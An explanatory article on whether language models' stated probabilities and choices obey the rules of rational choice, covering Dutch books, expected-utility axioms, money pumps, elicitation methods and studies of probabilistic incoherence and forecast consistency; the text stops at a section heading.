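# Do language models obey the axioms of rational choice? Studies of Dutch books, framing effects and inconsistent preferences

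## What rules is a rational agent supposed to follow, and how can a language model break them?

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs, wishes and choices should fit together. Its standard account of rationality allows an agent to want anything and to be badly mistaken about the world, as long as its probabilities do not contradict one another and its choices fit a single ranking of the options. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists worked out these rules in the first half of the twentieth century with human beings in mind. Since 2023, researchers have applied them to large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People now consult these models for forecasts and for advice on decisions.

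Four early studies tested different rules, though later papers often cite them together as proof that language models are irrational. Betz and Richardson (2023) and Zhu and Griffiths (2024) looked at probabilities, Chen and colleagues (2023) at spending choices, and Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) at reasoning errors known from human psychology. The studies also did not all find violations. Chen and colleagues found GPT's spending largely consistent, and Hagendorff and colleagues found that ChatGPT mostly avoided the errors earlier models had made.

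### Probabilities and bets

Write P(A) for the probability that an agent gives to a claim A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives three basic rules:

- P(A) lies between 0 and 1.
- If A is a logical truth, P(A) = 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Other rules follow from these. "It rains or it does not rain" is a logical truth, and its two halves cannot both be true, so P(rain) + P(no rain) = 1. If A entails B, A cannot be more probable than B, because B is true whenever A is, and perhaps in other cases too.

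A stated probability is the number an agent gives when asked how likely an event is. A set of stated probabilities is coherent if some probability distribution agrees with all of them. In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti tied coherence to betting, an idea the British philosopher Frank Ramsey had mentioned in passing a decade earlier. Suppose an agent who gives a claim a probability of 0.6 is willing to buy or sell, for 0.60, a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A Dutch book is a set of bets, priced at the agent's own stated probabilities, on which the agent loses money whatever happens.

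If an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain, a bettor can sell the agent a ticket on each outcome for 0.60, with each ticket paying 1 if its outcome happens. The agent spends 1.20 on the two tickets, but exactly one will pay, so the agent loses 0.20 whether or not it rains.

| | Ticket on rain | Ticket on no rain | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | +0.40 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
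| It stays dry | −0.60 | +0.40 | −0.20 |

If the agent had assigned 0.4 to both claims, the bettor would have bought the two tickets for 0.80 and collected 1. A bettor can exploit less obvious mistakes in the same way. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes a man who is 60 percent confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30 percent confident that she is an astrophysicist. He will therefore pay £50 for a £100 bet that she is both, and sell a £100 bet that she is an astrophysicist for £40, which leaves him £10 down. If Sarah is both, the payouts cancel and he stays £10 down, but if she is an astrophysicist and not an activist, he owes another £100.

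De Finetti's theorem says that probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026, *Dutch Books for Language Models*). If the stated probabilities all come from one distribution, every bet priced at those probabilities has an expected gain of zero under that distribution, and so does any bundle of such bets. A bundle that lost money in every possible outcome would have a negative expected gain, so no such bundle can exist. Conversely, each broken rule gives a way to construct a sure loss, as with the two tickets on the rain.

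The theorem lets researchers test a language model without knowing what later happened, using only questions with known logical relations. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a model fails if it gives different probabilities for the same event described in different ways, if its probabilities fall along a chain of six events that each contain the one before, or if its probabilities for an event and its opposite do not add up to one. Such tests are always partial. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, notes that checking a large set of logically connected claims for full coherence is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Perfect coherence across all of an agent's possible opinions is therefore an ideal for both people and machines.

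Philosophers dispute whether the threat of a Dutch book proves anything about rationality. An incoherent agent may never meet a clever bettor, or may decline to bet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the same incoherent prices also offer a sure gain to an agent who happens to be on the other side of the bets. The blog post's objection concerns the link between confidence and betting. If that link is only a strong tendency, a sure loss may result from a fault in the betting rather than in the beliefs.

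These objections matter less for the model studies, where the bettor is imaginary and the sure loss is a way to show that several numbers contradict one another. The studies do, however, need to treat a model's answers as prices. For Andrews and Sarkar, coherence is a property of the responses, which may or may not correspond to anything worth calling the model's beliefs.

### Preferences and expected utility

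The classic rules for choices are four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. In the table, A ≽ B means the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ~ B means it finds them equally good, and pA + (1−p)C is a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two options. | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
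| Transitivity | Whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1−p)C ~ B for some p |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for 0 < p < 1 |

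Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if one can assign each outcome a number u, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to derive utilities from preferences, using the example of someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday. Suppose u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. If this person finds Bangkok exactly as good as a gamble with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam, then u(Bangkok) = 0.75.

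The theorem does not require the agent to do such sums, only that its choices look as if they came from maximising expected utility. This is useful for studying language models, whose inner workings are hard to read, but it also limits what passing a test can prove. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that a model whose moral choices fit a neat ranking may still have produced them by a process with no moral content.

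The axiom people most famously break is independence. Many people would take a certain $1 million over a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but would take a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into both options, so under independence the preference should not change.

Completeness and continuity are also disputed. Completeness requires a rational person to be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty, and some doubt that rationality demands this. Continuity implies that there is some probability of death one would accept for $10, which is also doubted but probably true, since people cross the street to pick up a banknote. Completeness is an odd thing to test in a language model. For economists who equate preference with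 choice, it holds automatically, because a forced choice always produces a winner. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested it with two-way questions in economics and ethics that called for a definite comparison, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on offer. These tests detect when a model dodges the question, which is different from a person being unable to compare two goods.

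The four axioms rest on a further requirement, invariance, which means that a choice should not depend on how someone describes, orders or labels the same options. The theorem assumes invariance, since its letters stand for the options themselves and not for sentences about them. A framing effect is a violation of invariance in which different words for the same options change the choice, as when a patient accepts an operation with 90 percent survival but refuses one with 10 percent mortality. Invariance also requires equivalent wordings of a claim to get the same probability, which Dragonevskiy calls the law of one price, a phrase borrowed from economics. Invariance is the hardest rule to ignore for language models, because they receive every option and claim as words.

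### The money pump

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it had at the start but less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example set in 1955. A job candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because the higher rank outweighs a $500 difference in pay, but prefers C to A because C pays $1,000 more. The dean charges $20 for every swap. The candidate swaps A for C, C for B, and B for A, which leaves them with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the process.

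The standard objection is that a candidate who knew which offers were coming would not accept them all. Suppose for simplicity that only the last swap costs money. The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave them with A minus the fee, while refusing it would leave them with C, which they prefer. So they take the first swap, refuse the second and keep C without paying anything. Gustafsson accepts this objection to the standard pump.

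He replies by moving the payment to the start. The dean first offers to leave the candidate alone with A for a small fee. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer B in exchange for A, and if the candidate refuses that too, C in exchange for A. Reasoning backwards again, the candidate would accept C at the last offer. The middle offer is therefore effectively a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. The opening offer is then a choice between B and A minus the fee, and the candidate prefers to pay as long as the fee is small enough. The candidate's foresight now makes the scheme work, because it leads them to pay for A when they could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

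Gustafsson's argument depends on two disputable premises, that only the options still open should matter at each step and that a rational set of preferences must not lead to such a loss in any possible situation, however unlikely. An agent who could make a plan at the start and stick to it would refuse all three offers. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) draws the more modest lesson that Dutch books and money pumps work only on agents who decide on each offer separately, so the rules are safeguards for anyone who means to decide that way.

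That condition fits language models rather well. In Andrews and Sarkar's main experiment, the model gets every question in a fresh session, without access to the other questions or answers, because that is how questions from different users arrive. The model therefore cannot see the whole package of bets, and any consistency in its answers has to come from how it answers each question separately.

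### Getting an answer out of a model

Elicitation is the procedure a researcher uses to get a probability or a choice from a model. It covers the prompt, the answer format, the number of questions per prompt and the number of repeats. These details matter because a language model does not have one fixed answer to a question. It generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token according to those probabilities.

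Temperature controls how randomly the model draws its next token. At temperature T, the chance of a token is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the model's score for that token. If two tokens have chances of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes them about 0.84 and 0.16, and at zero the model always takes the likelier one. A model that picks one of two options 51% of the time at temperature 1 will therefore pick it every time at temperature zero, which makes a slight preference look like a firm one.

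Many early experiments set the temperature to zero to get repeatable answers, but this is often no longer possible. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that the model ignores the setting, and the documentation for Kimi, a family of Chinese models, lists temperature as fixed for one of its models. Andrews and Sarkar set it to 1 wherever the provider accepts a value. They asked GPT-OSS-120B, the model they study most closely, each question five times, and asked fourteen other models each question once.

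The two main ways to obtain a probability from a model are to ask for a number, which gives the stated probability, and to read the probability that the model assigns internally to a token or a sentence. These measure different things. The internal probability of a sentence reflects how likely that string of words is, so a true claim in clumsy wording may receive a low probability. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) favors asking, partly because the model can reason before answering and partly because asking requires no access to the model's internals. The drawback is that the stated number may change from one draw to the next.

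It is not settled whether a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities better predict whether its answers are correct. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that some studies find stated confidence better calibrated, meaning that claims given 70 percent confidence are true closer to 70 percent of the time, while others favour token probabilities. It also reports that the result can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same.

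Researchers usually force the model to choose by describing two options, labelling them, and telling it to reply with a label. They then count the replies over many repeats or read the probabilities of the two labels directly. In this literature, saying that a model "prefers" A means only that it picks A, or picks it more often. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* observes that an indifferent model with no bias towards a label or a position should give each label half the probability.

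*Sparks of Rationality* asks the model to choose between each pair from a set of three options and looks for circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. To test independence, it checks whether the model's choice between two gambles changes when a third is mixed into both. In the tests of independence and continuity, the prompt also instructs the model to maximise money. A failure on these tests therefore shows that the model did not carry out a goal it had been given, but it isn't evidence about the model's own preferences.

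A conversational model answers directly, while a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps first. Researchers who read the probability of a model's first token are measuring its response before it has written any such steps. For this reason, Wasson and colleagues ran their five models without reasoning, and they acknowledge that models allowed to elaborate have reached different conclusions. A result from first-token probabilities therefore cannot be assumed to match what the same model would answer after working through the problem.

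### Wrong, noisy or inconsistent

Inaccuracy is a mismatch between an answer and the world, and an agent can be inaccurate without breaking any of the rules above. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 percent. The forecast is absurd but coherent. An agent who puts rain at 0.6 and no rain at 0.6 is incoherent, because the two probabilities should add up to 1, but its figure for rain may happen to be exactly right.

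Random variation, meaning different answers to the same question on different occasions, need not be irrational. An agent that is indifferent between tea and coffee can pick either, and Wasson and colleagues allow for a decision-maker who holds several rankings and uses different ones for different choices. Variation can also look like a violation of transitivity. Suppose a model draws with equal probability from three transitive rankings of x, y and z: x above y above z, y above z above x, and z above x above y. Over many repeats, it picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, each about two-thirds of the time. A researcher who records only the majority choice for each pair will report a cycle.

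Noise also affects tests of probability. If a model's probabilities for rain and for no rain both vary around 0.5 from run to run, they will rarely sum to exactly one in a single run, even though their averages do. Andrews and Sarkar look for a Dutch book in each run and then average the profits, so their main figure includes any profit due to noise. In a separate version of the experiment, they average the answers first, which removes much of the noise.

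An inconsistency is systematic when neither error about the world nor chance can explain it. For example, a model might put rain at 0.6 and no rain at 0.6 every time, or keep favouring whichever option comes first. Wasson and colleagues asked models which of two moral wrongs was worse, then asked again with the two in reverse order. They used first-token probabilities, so random sampling did not affect the results. Across six groups of scenarios and five models, reversing the order changed the ranking of moral principles or the violations of transitivity in 26 of 30 comparisons. The order in which a question mentions loyalty is no reason to rank it differently, though the severity of the case might be.

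## Do models' stated probabilities obey the rules of probability?

Questions about two events at once allow more checks than questions about one event and its opposite. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used two-event questions to look for systematic errors.

The researchers tested four then-current models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, and a large and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events. Twelve pairs were about the weather on a randomly selected day in England in 2025, such as "icy" and "snowy", and twelve were about politics and society, such as Britain and Greece each leaving the European Union by 2025. For each pair, A and B, they asked separately for the probability of A, of B, of both, of A without B, of B without A, and of at least one. They told the models to reply only with a number, which left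 no room for written reasoning. They ran every question at temperature 0, and five times at temperature 1.

### Identities that should equal zero

A probabilistic identity is a combination of probabilities that equals zero under any probability distribution. The best known is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. Adding P(A) to P(B) double-counts the cases where both happen, so subtracting P(A and B) leaves P(A or B). Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by a bettor's profit, whereas Zhu and Griffiths measure it by how far from zero eight such combinations are when calculated from the model's stated probabilities. Three of the eight show the pattern.

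| Identity | Surplus of positive terms | Value if every answer is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B) | 1 | 0.5 |
| P(A without B) + P(B without A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 | 1 |

A bias that raises every answer by the same amount cancels out in the first identity, remains once in the second and twice in the third. Earlier experiments had found this pattern in people, whose answers average close to zero on balanced identities and deviate about twice as far with two surplus terms as with one. Zhu and Griffiths found the same relationship in all four models. The larger model in each family deviated less, and lowering the temperature also reduced the deviations a little, but no model was fully coherent.

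The last column of the table also shows that satisfying a single identity proves little. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would satisfy the first identity perfectly.

The repeated answers at temperature 1 resembled people's in a second way. The variance of the five answers to a question was highest when their mean was near 0.5 and fell as the mean approached 0 or 1, forming an inverted U. In the larger models the curve was lower and extended closer to 0 and 1. This pattern is weaker evidence of a human-like process than the identities are, because numbers between 0 and 1 have to bunch together when their mean is close to either end, and five answers give only a rough estimate of a variance.

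### The Bayesian Sampler

Zhu and Griffiths explain both patterns with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment that Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater published in 2020. Suppose someone estimates the chance of rain by recalling N days, of which x were rainy. Using x/N as the estimate would be unreliable with a small sample, since three dry days out of three would put the chance of rain at zero. In the theory, the person therefore combines the sample with a prior, an opinion held before seeing any evidence. The prior is a Beta(β, β) distribution, a symmetric curve between 0 and 1 that concentrates more tightly around 0.5 as β grows. Bayes' rule then gives the estimate (x + β)/(N + 2β), as if the person had recalled β extra rainy days and β extra dry ones.

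If the underlying probability is θ, x averages Nθ, and the average answer is

E = Nθ/(N + 2β) + β/(N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. On average, an impossible event gets 0.1, a certain event gets 0.9, and an event with probability 0.5 gets 0.5.

Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B without A, and 0.8 for A or B, which are coherent because 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The average answers are 0.58, 0.26 and 0.74, so the second identity in the table comes to 0.58 + 0.26 − 0.74 = 0.10 instead of zero. In general, the θ parts cancel, and each term contributes β/(N + 2β) with its own sign. An identity with one surplus positive term therefore averages β/(N + 2β), which is 0.1 here, and one with two surplus positive terms averages 0.2. When N = 0, the person always answers 0.5, and the identities take the values in the table's last column.

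The theory also produces the inverted U, because the variance of the answers is Nθ(1 − θ)/(N + 2β)², which peaks at θ = 0.5. A larger N lowers this curve and shrinks the deviations, which would explain the results for larger models if those models behaved like people who draw more samples.

In 2014, Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed a rival account, probability theory plus noise. It replaces the prior with random error, assuming that the person misreads each sample with probability d, counting a rainy day as dry or a dry day as rainy. The average answer is then (1 − 2d)θ + d, and with d = 0.1 this is again 0.8θ + 0.1. The two accounts can therefore give the same average for every identity, and Zhu and Griffiths accept that their data do not clearly distinguish between them.

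Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because of how language models learn. Under certain assumptions, predicting the next word is mathematically equivalent to Bayesian inference about the hidden process that produced the text. One assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the order of the items does not matter, and they concede that this may not hold for tokens. Their experiment did not test the link to training, which remains a conjecture.

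In these simple forms, both accounts also imply that the answers for a claim and its negation should add up to 1 on average, even when the other identities fail. If the average answer for a claim is 0.8θ + 0.1, the average for its negation is 0.8(1 − θ) + 0.1, and the two sum to exactly 1. The six questions could not test this.

### A claim and its negation

Later studies asked about negations directly. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, built a set of 517 uncertain claims, each with a negation, a narrower version and a broader version. One claim is that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people, and it becomes broader if it also allows the averages to be equal. GPT-4o drafted the claims and the researchers checked them by hand. They tested six models on 400 of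 the claims and GPT-4o on 100, and averaged five answers to each question. These are the results for four of the models and the average for all seven when the prompt simply asked for a probability:

| Model | Claim and negation miss 100% by more than 10 points | Narrower claim gets a lower probability | Broader claim gets a higher probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 94% | 60% | 73% |
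| Gemma 2 (9B) | 83% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53% | 63% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 66% | 74% |
| Average of seven models | 72% | 58% | 72% |

The last two columns overstate the models' failures because Freedman and Toni count ties as failures. A model that gives 70% to both a claim and a narrower version of it may be insensitive to the difference, but it has not broken a rule of probability. Ties do not affect the negation column, where even GPT-4o's probabilities for a claim and its negation missed a total of 100% by more than 10 points in 59% of cases. Telling it to think step by step reduced that share only to 56%.

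*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) reports whether the totals were too high or too low, which the figures above do not show. It gave 16 models 60 scenarios, such as someone taking an exam, and asked in separate prompts for the probability of success and of failure, which should total 100. The average total ranged from 92.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 116.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, with GPT-5.4 at 110.0. The totals were correct when a scenario stated the relevant probability, so the problem arose only when the models had to form their own estimates.

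Such totals count against the simple Bayesian Sampler and its rival for these models, because both imply an average of 100. A lopsided prior could produce other totals, but it would have to be skewed low for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and high for GPT-5.4. Cho and Koshiyama also compared versions of the same model before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. This training lowered the total in all five pairs of Qwen models and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models, so next-word prediction cannot be the whole explanation. Cho and Koshiyama call a total above 100 optimism, but it could result from too high a figure for either success or failure.

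Even within one model, the probabilities of a statement and its negation can add up to more than 1 by one measure and less than 1 by another. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning switched off, whether a given label applied to a text and whether it did not. Across 480 such pairs, the model's stated probabilities added up to 1.05 on average, while the internal probabilities of its first token added up to 0.74. In 196 pairs, the internal probabilities favored "no" for both the statement and its negation. A model's measured incoherence therefore depends partly on how its probabilities are elicited.

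### GPT-5 and people

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reports a much more favorable result. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, 553 Americans had each made 78 probability judgments about whether Donald Trump or Joe Biden would win certain states, alone or in combination. GPT-5, a reasoning model, answered the same questions in 553 separate runs, each prompted with the age, gender, education and home state of one participant.

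A conjunction fallacy occurs when "A and B" gets a higher probability than at least one of A and B, and a disjunction fallacy occurs when "A or B" gets a lower probability than at least one of them. The fallacy is double if "A and B" gets a higher probability than both events, or "A or B" gets a lower probability than both.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction judgments with a fallacy | 58.5% | 18.8% |
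| Disjunction judgments with a fallacy | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of conjunction fallacies that are double | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Average gap between P(Trump wins) + P(Biden wins) and 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |

GPT-5's training data included the 2020 election result, which might have made the task easier. But when the researchers repeated the test with 100 of the profiles and unnamed candidates in the 2028 election, the fallacy rates fell further, to 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for disjunctions. The rates also include very small errors. If Trump is almost certain to win Missouri, the probability that he wins both Missouri and Ohio is almost the same as the probability that he wins Ohio alone, and rating the first just one point higher than the second counts as a fallacy.

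The near-perfect sums in the last row are weak evidence of coherence, because GPT-5 could see its earlier answers. To imitate human working memory, Imannezhad and colleagues showed it its seven most recent questions and answers. The six questions about single states came first, so when GPT-5 gave a probability for Biden in Ohio, it could still see any answer it had already given for Trump there. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that a model shown all the candidate answers together can make its probabilities coherent by simple arithmetic. The fallacies reappeared in the questions about combinations, most of which came after the single-state answers had dropped out of view. GPT-5.4's average total of 110 on separate prompts also suggests that seeing earlier answers improves the sums, although the scenarios were different. Imannezhad and colleagues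 expect memory to matter little, but they did not vary how many earlier answers GPT-5 could see.

They also found that GPT-5's two fallacy rates had a correlation of 0.97 across runs, compared with 0.03 in people. They take this as a sign that one mechanism causes both fallacies, but acknowledge that it may be an artefact of rates so close to zero. The study's design could also explain the correlation without a shared mechanism, because about half the runs concerned one set of three states and half another, and the choice of set strongly affected both rates.

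### Passing without good judgment

Visible answers are one of several shortcuts to passing a coherence test. In Li and colleagues' study, exactly one of three possible labels applied to each text. They point out that a system could pass all their checks without reading the text, by always giving 1/3 to "the label is X" and 2/3 to "the label is not X".

A model can also pass a consistency test by stating extreme confidence. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested a Qwen reasoning model on questions that take two steps to answer. The confidence in the full answer should equal the confidence in the first step multiplied by the confidence in the second step, given the first. The model did well on this test because it stated confidence close to 1 almost everywhere, and 1 × 1 = 1. The same habit produced large errors when the researchers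 sampled several different answers to one question and added up the model's confidence in each. The total should have been 1 but was off by about 5 on average.

A model may also recognize the test. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on a well-known problem. The problem asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials of the original version and wrongly in all 500 trials of an edited one. A plausible reason is that Jev was familiar with the original, which psychologists have discussed since 1983.

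### Frontier models in late 2026

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) designed a test that rules out most of these shortcuts. Potash asked the model each question in a separate conversation, used new items, and calculated the right answers in advance. The test uses the law of total probability, under which the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities in each possible situation, weighted by how likely each situation is.

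One item concerns an invented textile plant that may close. The prompt gives several news sources' reports and track records, and the model must use them to infer whether a newspaper, the *Vigoum Gazette*, is careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant's probability of closing is 0.114 if the *Gazette* is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each number separately and compared the model's direct answer for the overall probability with the one implied by its other answers.

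The two differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worst of the seven models, with an average gap large enough to turn 50% into 59%. All seven were close to perfect on simple items that supplied every number. The gaps were generally largest when the prompt described the sources' reliability in words and the event required several linked claims to be true.

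Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate noise from persistent incoherence. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while Gemini's tended to persist. Averaging several answers would therefore remove much of GLM's gap but not Gemini's. Opus showed no detectable persistent incoherence, and GPT-6.1 Sol showed a small amount.

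In every model, larger gaps went with less accurate answers. This is partly unavoidable, since two conflicting answers cannot both be right, but it lets a user spot unreliable probabilities without knowing the truth. The persistent gaps differed in direction, with Haiku's direct answers tending to be higher than its other answers implied and Gemini's tending to be lower. The four models in Zhu and Griffiths's study had all erred in the same direction, which made a common cause plausible. Potash attributes the newer errors to each model's training.

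## How much could a bettor win from a model's forecasts?

The studies of stated probabilities measured incoherence in units that are hard to compare, such as the size of a sum that should be zero, the share of answers with a fallacy, or the gap between two answers. A bettor's guaranteed profit is a common unit for measuring all of these. The idea came from earlier work on finding mistakes in forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

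### Checking forecasts before the outcome is known

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for a way to test AI models on questions whose answers people do not know. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. At least one forecast must be wrong, although nobody can yet say which.

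They first tried the idea on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns does not change who is winning, but across 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, shifted by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects. It refused bail to 78 suspects but granted it when the same suspects were given a worse criminal record.

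The forecasting test used 380 questions in 1,220 variants. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 reasoned in writing before they answered, and the researchers took the median of several runs. They scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and called anything above 0.2 a strong violation.

| Check | What should hold | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A claim and its opposite total 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
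| Paraphrase | Rewording a question does not change the probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts of, say, the 100-metre world record never get slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on every check except Bayes' rule, where it improved only a little. The Bayes' rule score is not quite comparable with the others because it is the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so a difference of 0.04 already counts as a strong violation. When Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times without rewording it, randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations they had found.

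Doing better on one check did not help with the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together, its rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases.

### Putting a price on an inconsistency

Scores like these are hard to combine, and some of them treat very different mistakes alike. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6, the total differs from 1 by 0.1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 miss by the same amount, but the first implies odds of about 8 to 1 for the claim and the second implies 99 to 1.

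*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) scores each inconsistency by the profit it offers a trader. The model's stated probabilities are the opening prices in an automated market. A trader who moves a claim's price from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the claim turns out true, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it turns out false. The score, called the arbitrage metric, is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

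With prices of 0.5 for a claim and 0.6 for its opposite, the trader does best by lowering them to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the claim is true, the trader loses 0.107 on the first price and gains 0.117 on the second. If it is false, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. The profit is 0.01 either way. The same formula gives a guaranteed profit of 0.057 for prices of 0.89 and 0.01, more than five times as much. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed when the guaranteed profit reached 0.01, so they ignored smaller inconsistencies.

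The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, some both with and without written reasoning, on ten logical rules. Most models answered 5,000 sets of related questions, with each question in a separate query. The questions came from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and from news articles. All had known outcomes from after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could also compute each model's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

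The table shows how often o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, failed each check on the website questions. The last two columns give the correlation across models between average guaranteed profit and Brier score.

| Rule | o1-mini fails | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A reworded question gets the same probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
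| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A or B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B without A) | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same product rule for three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
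| P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chance of each | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The product rules for conditional probabilities were the best guide to accuracy. The negation rule was unreliable, since models that did better on it tended to be worse forecasters on the news questions. Across all ten rules, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. A second metric, which measures how many standard deviations a set of answers lies from a coherent forecaster's, gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

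These correlations do not show that coherence causes accuracy. Paleka and colleagues note that better models tend to be better at both. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the arbitrage metric. The researchers left out any forecaster that did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5. When they corrected a model's answers to fit one rule, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

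Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 sets of questions about events up to 2028, which can reveal contradictions years before anyone can score the forecasts. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small Qwen model on forecasting questions reduced a bettor's guaranteed profits on these sets by 15% overall, but raised them by 46% on questions paired with their negations.

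### The largest guaranteed profit

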